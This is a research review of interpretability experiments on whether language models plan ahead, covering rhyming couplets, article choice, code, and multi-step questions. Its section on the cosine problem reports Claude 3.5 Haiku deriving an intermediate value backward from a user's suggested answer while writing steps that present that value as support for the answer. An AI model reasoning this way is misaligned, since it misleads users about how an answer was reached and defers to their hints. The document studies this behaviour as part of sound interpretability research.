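Ma and Rui found a position that controls the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but they did not test whether the model writes the line to suit the rhyme. They recorded only whether the last word rhymed, and their prompts supplied the first few words of the second line, so the model could not adapt those words.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used 985 opening lines on 43 topics, and the largest model produced a perfect rhyme for about 60% of them. They used transcoder features to piece together a circuit for rhyming. The model shows little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Around the middle of that line, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry become active and direct attention to the end of the first line. This attention brings features for the rhyme into the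 second line, where they stay active until they help produce a rhyming word.

Hanna and Ameisen then altered those rhyme features at the end of the first line, multiplying the original ones by −3 and adding those from another couplet at seven times their normal strength. In the larger models, the second line ended in the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, or 60% if matching vowels were enough. The words before the rhyme also changed, but this did not seem to make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the last word and had a model with the altered features fill it in, the model produced the new rhyme just as often after the original line as after the line written with the altered features.

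This seems to conflict with the regeneration results of Maar and colleagues. The choice of models can't explain the conflict, because both studies included Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The results differ because the model could still use the first line in only one of the studies. Maar and colleagues removed that line, so any tendency to rhyme had to come from the second line, and they looked for a rate above chance. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering it. A model that can look up the required sound may find a suitable word after almost any line. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every" can end in "trick" or "strain". Hanna and Ameisen's test is harder to pass because preparation has to add something beyond what the model gains by looking up the rhyme.

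The test is also rather insensitive. Steering produced the new rhyme in well under half of the couplets, so many of the steered lines may never have been leading towards it. Including those lines would hide some of the benefit of preparation in the others. The results for the 8B and 14B models did lean slightly in the direction that backward planning predicts. In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen also found features for a specific word that became active shortly before the model wrote it, such as a "night" feature before "in the night". They suspect that the model uses these features to plan short phrases rather than whole lines.

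Both results are compatible with weak backward planning. The rhyme influences the last few words of many lines enough for the regeneration test to detect, but the model rarely depends on that preparation to complete the rhyme.

| Study | Models | What the researchers altered | Did the rhyme follow? | Did the middle of the line prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, one couplet | Features for the coming word | Only when altered just before the rhyme | No |
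| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | An averaged rhyme direction at the last word or newline | At the last word in all models; strongly at the newline in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B | Yes, more than chance predicts |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Rhyme-sound features at the end of the first line | In up to about 40% of cases in the larger models | The words changed but suited the new rhyme no better |
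| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | The whole state at the last word or newline | At the last word in nearly all models; at the newline only in Gemma-3-27B (63%) | Not measured |
| Jacopin | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B | Word features at the newline; the whole newline state in Gemma-2-2B | No (11 of 1,260 lines after patching, 4 without) | No; injected words opened the line instead |

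### Changing the plan or changing the first line

The most widely replicated finding is that altering a model's state at the last word of the first line alters the rhyme. It is also the hardest to interpret, because a model that improvises by looking back for a sound to match would respond in the same way as one that plans. If researchers replace the state at "fright" with the state at "fear", the model writes the second line much as if the first had ended in "fear", and it could end that line with "appear" whether or not it had planned to. Editing the prompt would have the same effect, so the effect alone doesn't show that the model plans.

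The layers at which these interventions work support this reading. Ma and Rui print five examples of a successful patch at the last word, and in four of them the patch was in one of the model's first three layers. The state at a word in such early layers encodes little more than which word it is. Maar and colleagues likewise found that steering at the last word usually works best in the lower layers. They take the success of this steering as evidence of a planned rhyme at that position, but the position has to encode the sound of its own word whether or not the model has planned a rhyme.

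The same doubt applies to the forward planning that Hanna and Ameisen report in couplets. They consider the rhyme features at the end of the first line the most likely planning features, and these features do cause the later rhyme. But in the circuit they describe, the model retrieves the sound well into the second line. If it then chooses the word only at the last position, it is improvising in the sense used here, even though information from an earlier position determined which words would rhyme.

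Ma and Rui formally define a planning site as any position where a transplanted state redirects the rhyme, which would include the last word in most of their models. In their conclusions, however, they use the label more narrowly, saying that only Gemma-3-27B has such a site and that the other models condition on the rhyme word. The narrower use is more helpful because the newline is not one of the words to be rhymed with, and a model does not have to copy the rhyme there if it can use the original word.

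Last-word steering can still provide evidence about the middle of the line. Researchers can keep the opening text the same and change only the rhyme sound, along with any subject matter in the vector. If the model then writes different middle words that make the new rhyme more likely even when the first line is removed, the required sound must have influenced those words. This holds whether the steering changed a stored plan or the model's record of the first line. The regeneration test is therefore still evidence of backward planning, but the steering result it builds on provides little evidence of where the model keeps a plan.

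Patching the newline avoids the most obvious form of the problem, but the newline could also contain a simple copy of the last word's sound. Jacopin's design and Ma and Rui's both rule out some alternatives by using poems that differ in only one word. If the poems differed in many ways, transplanting the newline state could change the rhyme by carrying over the other poem's theme. With these poems, the state can carry little except the changed word and its consequences, but that still includes the word's sound, which the five heads in Gemma-3-27B seem to copy.

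A less prominent result from Maar and colleagues suggests that the newline in Gemma-2-9B holds more than a leftover copy of the preceding line's final sound. They found a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night". In couplets with that rhyme, it was also active at the newline after the first line, but not at the newline after the second. Both lines end in the same sound, so a simple copy should have appeared at both newlines, but the feature was active only where another rhyme was still to come. In Llama-3.1-8B, which does not respond to newline steering, a comparable feature did not show this pattern. These observations cover only one feature in each model, and they show that Gemma stores a requirement for the next line's sound but not that it has picked a word.

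### A chosen word or only a sound

Injecting "green" at the newline made Haiku end the next line with "green" even though it didn't rhyme, which a stored sound cannot explain. Most of the open-model experiments switched the model from one rhyme family to another, so a stored sound is enough to explain their results.

Maar and colleagues tested whether models plan a specific word or only a rhyme sound. They tried to steer Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B between "night" and "light" after the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so a change of sound could not turn one into the other. Steering at the newline changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B, a smaller effect than they got with whole rhyme families. They conclude that planning a specific word may emerge only in larger models.

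Even this result may overstate how much the models choose a word in advance. Maar and colleagues calculated the vectors from opening lines that strongly suggested "night" or "light" as the next rhyme. Lines that suggest "night" are probably about darkness or sleep, so the vector could have made "night" more likely by shifting the second line toward those themes. The test also used only one opening line.

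The mental description "the model picks its last word before it starts the line" is accurate only if the model stores a word. A stored sound supports only the weaker description that the model keeps track of what it has to rhyme with.

### The effect of scale

Larger models rhyme better, and this alone raises many measures of planning. Maar and colleagues found that all their planning measures rose with rhyming ability, and that instruction-tuned models scored higher than base models. In Ma and Rui's Qwen3 series, patching the last word at all layers redirected the rhyme in 1% of completions at 0.6B, 42% at 4B and 76% at 32B. A model that seldom rhymes cannot produce a new rhyme when researchers try to induce one, so much of this increase may reflect better rhyming rather than a change in how the models produce rhymes.

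When Maar and colleagues restricted the comparison to cases where the model rhymed reliably, the measures were less closely correlated. Lines that began to change earlier under steering did not rhyme better, and the model sometimes produced the rhyming word before the line reached a natural end.

Model size alone doesn't determine whether steering at the newline works. Gemma-2-9B responds to it, while the larger Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B do not. Within Gemma-3, the 12B model shows no effect and the 27B model shows a large one. Every model with a clear effect so far comes from Google's Gemma series, so something in its design or training may matter as much as scale. Gemma also differs slightly in tokenization, treating a comma and the following line break as two tokens, whereas Qwen and Llama merge them into one. This can't fully explain the results, because the smaller Gemma-3 models also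 split the tokens and show no effect. Ma and Rui do not identify a cause.

The failure to find a newline plan in models below three billion parameters is therefore not surprising. Jacopin presents it as a limit on where the Haiku findings apply, not as a refutation of them. The result agrees with those for small models in the other studies, and it shows that a model can rhyme to some extent without the mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues described.

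Hanna and Ameisen offer a possible reason why backward planning lags behind. A model has to learn to prepare for each kind of ending, and in ordinary training it can first reduce its errors in many easier ways. Training also gives the model the correct preceding words at every step, so it rarely has to continue from its own poor preparation. They suggest that training models on their own generated text may push them more strongly to plan. None of the couplet studies tested this.

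### Evidence from a frontier model

There appears to be no couplet study of a 2026 frontier model on the scale of the open-model experiments. The closest is a demonstration on Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026), which introduced a method for turning a model's internal state into a written description. One language model writes the description, another tries to reconstruct the original state from it, and the pair is trained to make the reconstruction accurate. The descriptions produced for a couplet indicated that Opus 4.6 planned to end its rhyme with "rabbit".

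Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that this was the same carrot couplet and that Anthropic took the state from the newline. Reusing the couplet weakens the result as a replication, because it had been public since 2025 and could have been in Opus 4.6's training data. If it was, "rabbit" at the newline might be part of a remembered line. The model writing the description might also work out the likely rhyme itself from other information in the state.

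An intervention reduces that second worry. *How Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders Open the LLM Black Box*, a secondary account on besthub.dev, says the researchers edited the description, converted the edited text back into an internal state, and used the difference to steer the model at the line break. Opus 4.6 then ended its line with "ferocious mouse". The word before the ending also changed, from "starving" to "ferocious", though "ferocious" does little to prepare for "mouse".

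The researchers had changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", but also "carrots" to "cheese". The last edit alters what the first line was about, and a model that represented the man as having grabbed some cheese might mention a mouse without having planned to. A much better test of whether Opus 4.6 stores the word it plans to reach would be to steer with only "rabbit" changed, over many new couplets.

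## Do models plan ahead outside poetry?

Rhyme is a hard test of planning because many words separate the line break from the rhyme. Choosing between "a" and "an" tests planning over a much shorter distance, since the choice depends on how the next word begins. A model that reliably gets "an" right must have some information about a word it has not yet written.

Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning in Qwen-3 models with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected ending is "an accountant", and they recorded which article the model chose. Of their 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 called for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately.

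Every model got more than 80% of the "a" cases right. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters did so by writing "a" every time. The 4B and 8B models got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14B model got more than 80% of them.

### Removing and boosting the noun

In the 14B model's attribution graph for the accountant sentence, features for "accountant" are active at "is", before the model has written the article. These features activate features for saying "acc", the start of the word, which in turn activate features that make "an" more likely.

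Hanna and Ameisen then altered the features for the coming noun, setting them to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplying them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Removing the features made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect on "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default, which a model can write without having a noun ready, but then a correct "a" is no evidence of planning. As a check, they altered randomly chosen features instead. Removing those occasionally did some harm, but boosting them did not help.

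Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models. When these models wrongly wrote "a", they had far fewer noun features active than when they correctly wrote "an". They seem to have the link from noun to article, but often fail to activate the noun before writing the article.

A further experiment by Hanna and Ameisen implies that most of the noun features' influence passes through later features, as the graph indicates. Each feature also adds directly to the scores of the possible next words, and a feature for "accountant" might raise the score of "an" simply because the two words often occur together. Combined with a general tendency to write an article after "is", this direct effect would be enough to produce "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen altered the noun features while holding all the other features fixed, so that only the direct contribution could reach the output. The effects were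 much weaker, and boosting the noun features now hurt as often as it helped.

These experiments measured the article, so they concern backward planning. Forward planning also requires the noun features to cause the noun. Hanna and Ameisen steered the models with such features in short children's stories, and the models often went on to write the noun, though seldom with "a" or "an" in front of it. This shows that the features can produce the noun, but not that the model depends on them in the original sentence. After writing "an", the model could work out "accountant" again from the description.

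### A stored phrase or a planned word

A sceptic could say that the model treats "an accountant" as a single item that takes several tokens to write. Writing "an" would then be the first step in producing that item, and would involve no more planning than writing the first half of a long word.

Hanna and Ameisen answer this with a second task. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should continue with "is 1", and the verb depends on a subtraction. A model is much less likely to have stored "is 1 dog left" as a unit. The 8B and 14B models always chose "is" correctly, the 4B model scored just below chance, and the smaller ones mostly failed. The circuits contained features for "1" that activated features for "is", and removing or boosting the number features changed the verb as expected. "There is 1" is still a fairly common string, so the result weakens but does not rule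 out the sceptic's reading that the model stores "an accountant" as a phrase.

The smaller models failed even though they could do the arithmetic. When the researchers supplied the verb, even the smallest models gave the right number, including after the wrong verb, which produced sentences like "there are 1 dog". But they did not use that number to choose the verb one word earlier.

The 14B and 32B models made the opposite mistake. When the researchers supplied "is" but the answer was larger than one, they tended to write "1". A person who had worked out that three dogs were left, and then said "is" by mistake, would probably still say three. The larger models choose a verb that fits the number, but they also change the number to fit a supplied verb, so their behavior is less like carrying out a plan than it appears from their correct sentences.

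Both tasks test planning only a word or so ahead. To look for slightly longer preparation, Hanna and Ameisen took features for words such as "night" and "dream" from their couplet circuits and used them to steer the models in the children's stories. Sometimes a model's text led up to the word, as in "had a recurring dream". But even with the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent up to that point and led up to it.

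### Changing the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues found a similar dependence in all 23 models from their rhyme experiments. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and used questions that strongly suggest one or the other. For each pair, they computed a steering vector from 13 questions about each noun, then added it near the end of a question about one noun to steer the model towards the other. Steering from "eye" towards "heart" made both "heart" and "a" more common in the answers, and "an" less common.

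The steered noun still appeared much less often than in answers to questions about that noun. Maar and colleagues suspect that the model spreads its planned answer over several positions and layers, so that steering at one place captures only part of it.

The experiment shares a weakness with steering at the last word of a rhyming line. A vector that separates questions about eyes from questions about hearts may change what the model takes the question to be about, and the model would then answer "a heart" by whatever method it normally uses. The two nouns in each pair also take different articles, so the vector could encode "a rather than an" as well as "heart rather than eye", and the article might then change without the noun causing the change.

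Maar and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on Gemma-3-27B to distinguish the effect of steering on the answer from its effect on the grammar. They used questions whose answer was either 1 or 3, such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and had the model complete "Now there". At the question mark, they steered from one answer towards the other. When they steered from 3 to 1, the model switched to "is" in 9.4% of cases and to "1" in 9.0%. In the keys example, however, "is" appeared in 93% of the outputs and "1" in 58%. When they instead wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1". The verb alone could not have changed the number, so the steering must have carried information about the answer.

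When steered from 1 to 3, by contrast, the model switched to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never to "3", as one would expect if it chose the verb separately from the answer. The evidence for a planned answer therefore comes from one direction of steering and a small share of cases, in a test with only ten questions for each answer.

### Programs that prepare for a later step

Although Gemma-2-2B appears to improvise its rhyme in the carrot couplet, Nainani and colleagues found signs of planning when it wrote code. They applied the test they had used on the couplet to 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned version could solve. They reached a verdict on 24, classifying 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation.

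In one problem, the program has to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. The model began by sorting the list with "digits.sort()". A feature that favours "sort" was already active just before the model wrote "digits". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model began with "max_num =" instead, never sorted the list, and produced a program that failed. As with "an" before "accountant", the model seems to have written "digits" because "sort" was coming next.

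The researchers also gave the 24 problems to the base version of the model. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. It also often planned, but sometimes for the wrong token. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, it had features for the "2" in the correct formula and for a minus sign that led to a wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign features, the model produced the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but does not create it. The planning problems may also have been harder, which alone would explain the lower score.

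At least one of the plans the researchers report is doubtful. The instruction-tuned model solved the tetrahedral problem with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6, and the researchers trace its plan for the "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find". Judging by its position, "find" belongs to the opening instruction to write a function, before the prompt has mentioned tetrahedral numbers. The model's state at a word depends only on the text up to that point, so the state at "find" could not have contained a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature changed the program, but a feature can influence later code without representing a decision about it, and the researchers' criteria do not distinguish these two cases.

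### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues found a different kind of backward reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a problem that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku cannot calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote out steps in which the cosine was 0.8 and reached the user's answer.

The attribution graph for the digit "8" in 0.8 shows that the model worked backward from the user's suggested answer, 4, to calculate what the cosine would have to be. Features for "4" come from the user's suggestion, and features for "5" come from the problem and from the model's earlier statement that it would multiply by 5. Together, these lead to features for dividing by 5 and for the step from 4/5 to 0.8, which promote the digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or dividing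 by 5, the response moved away from 0.8.

The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.76, which is close enough to 0.8 that nobody could tell from the number alone that the model had derived it from the hint. Changing the hint is a better behavioural test, and when Lindsey and colleagues did so, the steps consistently led to the new suggestion. They also tried a version with the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate. In that version, the graph showed Haiku finding the square root of 64, and despite some second-guessing it ended with the correct answer whatever the user had suggested.

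In the couplet, Haiku generated "rabbit" itself and held it at the line break. In the cosine problem, the user supplied the target, so the model could use attention to retrieve it from the prompt and did not have to hold it. "Rabbit" made certain kinds of phrase more likely, whereas "4" entered a calculation that produced the missing step. The cosine problem is a clear case of backward planning, but it provides little evidence of forward planning, because ordinary multiplication would give 4 again once the model had written 0.8. Nainani and colleagues would have to classify this case as "can't say", since the target is already in the prompt.

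Lindsey and colleagues call the behaviour motivated reasoning, which suggests that the model wanted to agree with the user. It could also have believed the user. If a reliable person says that five times a number is 4, it is reasonable to infer that the number is 0.8. The division in the circuit fits both descriptions. To choose between them, researchers would need to know why the model attended to the hint, which the graph can't show because it takes attention as given. On either description, the written steps are misleading because they present the cosine as support for the answer, when the model had worked out the cosine from the answer.

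### Why a readable future is not a plan

In all of these experiments, researchers changed something inside the model or in its prompt. Hanna and Ameisen argue that probes can't replace such tests, using the example of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe applied at "4" could correctly predict that "10" comes three numbers later even if the model's state contains only "4", because the probe has learned the rest from seeing many such sequences. The model will work out "10" when it gets there.

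Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap in real models. Dong and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story, and took the probes' success as a sign of planning. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment, the probes again did fairly well on some models. But when they replaced the model's entire state at the end of one prompt with the state from a prompt that led to a different animal, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to that animal, and most kept the original one. The sentences also did not prepare for a particular animal. One described "a small, curious fox", where "cat" would have fitted just as well. The probes may have picked up clues about the story that were also available elsewhere in the prompt.

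Even when an earlier state helps predict a later word, the model may not have prepared it for that purpose. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, distinguish two possibilities. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help later, even though it is no use for the next token. On the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features most useful for predicting the next token happen to be the ones that will be useful later. After "The doctor", for example, features related to medicine help predict both the next word and a mention of a patient several words later.

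To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues used "myopic" training, in which each position learns only from the error in its own next-token prediction. This training doesn't reward computing anything solely for later positions, so comparing the resulting model with an ordinary one indicates how much pre-caching contributes. They found little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2, but it contributed more in larger models.

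A later study, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis for Gemma 2. Its simple linear predictors for tokens up to five places further ahead relied more on features that helped with the immediate next token than on features that showed signs of pre-caching. The result is an average over ordinary text, so a model could still prepare for later words in special cases such as rhyme.

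Pre-caching also differs from backward planning. The "accountant" feature at "is" would not count as pre-caching, because the model uses it immediately to help choose the next word. It counts as backward planning because a later noun shapes an earlier article. The "rabbit" feature at the line break is closer to pre-caching, since it is of little use in choosing "His". It becomes part of backward planning when it influences "like". A researcher looking for pre-caching and one looking for backward planning could therefore disagree about whether a model is planning, even if they agreed about everything it computed.

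### One capacity or several circuits

Hanna and Ameisen think Qwen-3 has a piecemeal collection of abilities rather than a general planning mechanism. In the successful circuits, features for a later word activate features for whatever has to come before it, but the second part of the circuit differs from task to task.

Performance on similar tasks supports this view. The base models were slightly better than the instruction-tuned ones at choosing "an", but much worse at choosing "is". In Spanish, the choice between "el" and "la" also depends on the coming noun, but no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right. The researchers found few planning features for this task, and altering them had little effect. This could be because the models are weak in Spanish. Qwen models are better at Chinese, where a number needs a measure word that suits the noun after it. When the researchers replaced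 the features for one planned noun with those for another, the measure word changed to match in up to 52.2% of cases, though they had only ten sentences.

Maar and colleagues more directly compared the components a model uses for rhyming and for answering questions. The attention heads that pass on the rhyme contribute little when the model answers a question, and a different head in a later layer seems to be more important there. How far ahead a model looks also varies. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports on models trained either on text generated from a formal grammar or on finding paths. In the grammar task, the models' internal computation carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while in path-finding it carried a good deal about tokens much further ahead. Information about later tokens doesn't by itself show that the models worked back from a destination.

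Evidence that a model plans in one task has so far been a poor guide to whether it plans in another, which suggests that "planning" may not be a single ability in these models. Qwen-3 14B uses a noun it has not yet written to choose "an", but hardly prepares for its rhymes. Gemma-2-2B seems to improvise "habit" at the end of a couplet but to prepare for "sort" in a program.

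## Do models answer two-step questions through an intermediate concept?

Mental descriptions give much firmer predictions about questions with an unstated middle step than about rhyming, because nobody can say exactly how far ahead a competent poet should plan. A system that knows Dallas is in Texas, knows Austin is the capital of Texas, and can draw inferences should be able to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It should also be able to combine any other pair of linked facts it knows.

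Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model may have worked out that the state was Texas and then recalled its capital. Or it may have gone straight from Dallas to Austin, perhaps because its training data contained a similar question with the answer. Anthropic describes a model that does the latter as "regurgitating".

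### Replacing Texas with California

Finding features for Texas inside the model would not show which of these explanations is right, because the word "Dallas" might evoke Texas just as "carrot" might evoke "rabbit".

The explanations predict different answers if researchers replace the model's representation of Texas with one of California and leave "Dallas" in the prompt. If Haiku goes straight from Dallas to Austin, the answer should still be Austin. If it looks up the capital of whichever state it has represented, the answer should change to Sacramento. If it does both, the answer will depend on how strongly the researchers inject California.

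Lindsey and colleagues first computed the attribution graph. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which makes the model more likely to name a capital city. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate features for saying "Austin". The researchers also found a shorter path to "Austin" that skips the "Texas" features.

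They then inhibited each group in Haiku itself. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku continued the sentence with something other than a capital.

The shortcut and the path through Texas both start at "Dallas", so inhibiting "Dallas" can't show which matters more. But the replacement answers suggest that Haiku represents the place and the kind of answer separately, and can lose one while keeping the other. If Haiku had stored the question and its answer as a single item, damaging that item should have made "Austin" less likely, but there would be no particular reason for another state's capital to replace it.

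The researchers repeated the analysis with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find features for California. The new graph had the same shape, with California and Sacramento replacing Texas and Austin. They then inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A stored link between Dallas and Austin does not predict this answer.

The swap shows that Haiku can take the second step, from its representation of a state to that state's capital, and that this step can outweigh whatever the shortcut contributes. It doesn't measure how much the original answer depended on Texas. California features combined with a request for a capital might produce "Sacramento" even in a model that usually answers by the shortcut. Without the swap, both paths lead to Austin, and either might have been enough. The evidence therefore supports "Haiku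 inferred Texas" better than it supports "Haiku said Austin because it inferred Texas".

Other replacements for Texas also changed the answer, but those that were not US states needed a stronger injection. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit. If so, the circuit is narrower than a general rule for finding the capital of any territory. But the prompt asks about a "state", so understanding the question could also make a system less likely to give an answer that wasn't a state capital.

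### The Dallas question in other graphs

A similar circuit appears in Gemma-2-2B, the small open model that seems to improvise its rhymes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a public graph of the Dallas prompt in which a person selected 22 features and sorted them into five named groups. The study's own version of the graph contains 1,182 features, so the hand-picked features make up less than 2% of the total.

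Some of the features that such summaries omit have little to do with finding a capital. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used a language model to label the features in a graph of almost the same prompt. The labels include the expected "Texas", "Dallas" and "say capital city", but one feature is labeled as "capital" in the financial sense and another as promoting "governor" after the name of a state.

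A suitable label is also a poor guide to whether the answer depends on a feature. *ADAG* (2026) presents an automatic method for grouping and describing features, and reports the results of steering one group at a time on the Austin question. Steering many of the groups, including one labelled "state capital names", left the probability of "Austin" above 99%. Steering either of two other groups reduced it to below 3%, but the model's most likely output was then a pair of asterisks in one case and a zero in the other, rather than another capital.

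### The search for a silent middle step

Researchers looked for unstated steps before they had attribution graphs. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". It tested whether mentioning the song made a model internally recall Stevie Wonder, and whether strengthening that recall helped the model use its stored information about his mother.

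The researchers found evidence of the full path in more than 80% of prompts for some types of question. On average, though, the evidence was substantial for the first step, recalling the singer, but only moderate for the second, using that recall to find his mother. Larger models were better at the first step, but there was no such trend for the second.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layers in which each step happens. They built 82,020 two-step questions and removed those that a model could answer by an obvious shortcut. For example, they shortened "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" to "The spouse of Imagine is". If a model still answered "Yoko Ono", they discarded the question for that model, because the model could answer without identifying John Lennon. The equivalent check for the Dallas prompt would ask for "the capital of Dallas".

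Biran and colleagues read an internal state by inserting it into a second prompt that led the model to describe what the state represented. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, they could first read the middle step (John Lennon, in the example) around layer 8 on average, at the end of the word "Imagine". They could first read the final answer around layer 17, at the end of the prompt. One would expect this order if the model found Lennon and then looked up his wife.

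The middle step was often present even when the model answered incorrectly. Biran and colleagues collected questions that a model got wrong although it could answer both parts separately. They could read the middle step in 41% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model. They suspect that the model sometimes identifies Lennon too late. A transformer runs through its layers once for each token, so if the model identifies Lennon only after passing the layer that stores the fact about his wife, it can't go back to use that layer.

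They tested this by copying a state from a later layer into an earlier one and letting the model continue from there, which gave it a second pass through some of its layers. In up to 66% of the failures, some choice of layers produced the right answer. That figure is an upper limit on what the repair can do, because it counts a question as fixed if any of the many choices worked. The timing data also fit the explanation only partly. The middle step appeared later in failures than in successes in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

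### Swapping unspoken steps in newer models

The Dallas experiment tested one question on a model from 2024. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study from July 2026, tests the same idea on more questions and newer versions of Claude. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated a direction in the model's internal state that tends to make the model output that word, immediately or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand texts so that the direction would not depend on any one context.

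Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the model's internal state and left everything else unchanged, its top answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated the swap on 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Few of these changes could be accidental, because each had to produce a specific new answer.

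The "spider" direction might already contain some "8", so swapping spider for ant could change the answer by swapping 8 for 6. To test this, the researchers swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it computes the number of legs.

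The study also provides evidence about whether the model needs the intermediate concept, which the Sacramento result does not. Sonnet 4.5 normally gets nearly all of the 50 questions right. The researchers removed the ten most active word directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. Its accuracy fell sharply, and it fell to nearly zero when they did this over a wide range of layers. The same removal had much less effect on the model's predictions for ordinary text. The removal is too broad to show that the spider concept alone was necessary, but the results make it unlikely that the model could have answered most of these questions by a shortcut.

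The researchers also tried the method on a couplet. The direction for "fight" was already active at the start of the second line, which the model ended with "coming fight". When they swapped "fight" for "light" at every position, the ending became "morning light". The new word rhymes with the first line, unlike the "green" that Lindsey and colleagues injected into Haiku, and the word before it changed to fit. This is evidence of backward planning in a newer model, but it is only one example, and a swap at every position can't show where the model stores its plan.

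If the model represents the middle step in a general form, the same swap should work for any question that depends on that step. The researchers replaced France with China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to fit China. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures involved concepts whose direction was already weak before the swap, so the model may have represented them in some other form that the method didn't detect.

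### Answers that arrive early or directly

Models don't always follow the order in the spider example, where the intermediate concept comes before the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions with up to four steps in two older open models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. In two-step questions, the middle step became readable before the answer, as Biran and colleagues had found. In four-step questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer became readable at around layer 4 on average, before the first of the three intermediate steps, which became readable between layers 5 and 6.

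A model that worked strictly step by step could not have the answer before the first step. Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many loosely related facts at once and that later layers select from them. If so, the early answer might be one candidate among several. The pattern may not hold for larger models. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 and then the answer 49 became the most prominent number in turn, but this too is a single example.

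Models seem to answer some two-step questions without an intermediate concept. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models 18 tasks that consist of one operation followed by another. When Llama 3 3B translated the opposite of an English word into Spanish, the researchers could clearly read the English opposite in the middle layers. But when the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director.

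In 82% of individual answers, the signal for the middle step was either strong or almost absent. The model used the direct method mainly on tasks where a single fixed shift in its numerical codes leads from the input to roughly the right answer. For example, the same shift might lead from many countries to their capitals. Whether a task showed a middle step was only weakly related to the model's accuracy on it (*r*² = 0.22).

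A reading method can miss a director that the model represents in an unusual form, but Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second method and supported them with interventions. Their finding is a problem for predicting mechanisms from mental descriptions. A sensible person would work out who directed the film and then recall when that person was born. Describing the model this way predicts the right answer, but those steps don't appear to take place in this model. We can't tell which method a model will use from the logical form of a question or from whether the model answers it correctly.

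### Knowing both facts and failing to combine them

A model that can infer should rarely fail a two-step question when it knows both facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick took the questions for which a model got each step right separately and counted how many it got wrong when the steps were combined. On four tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to 39% in the 405-billion version. The 405-billion version did no better than the 70-billion version, so greater size alone may not eliminate these failures.

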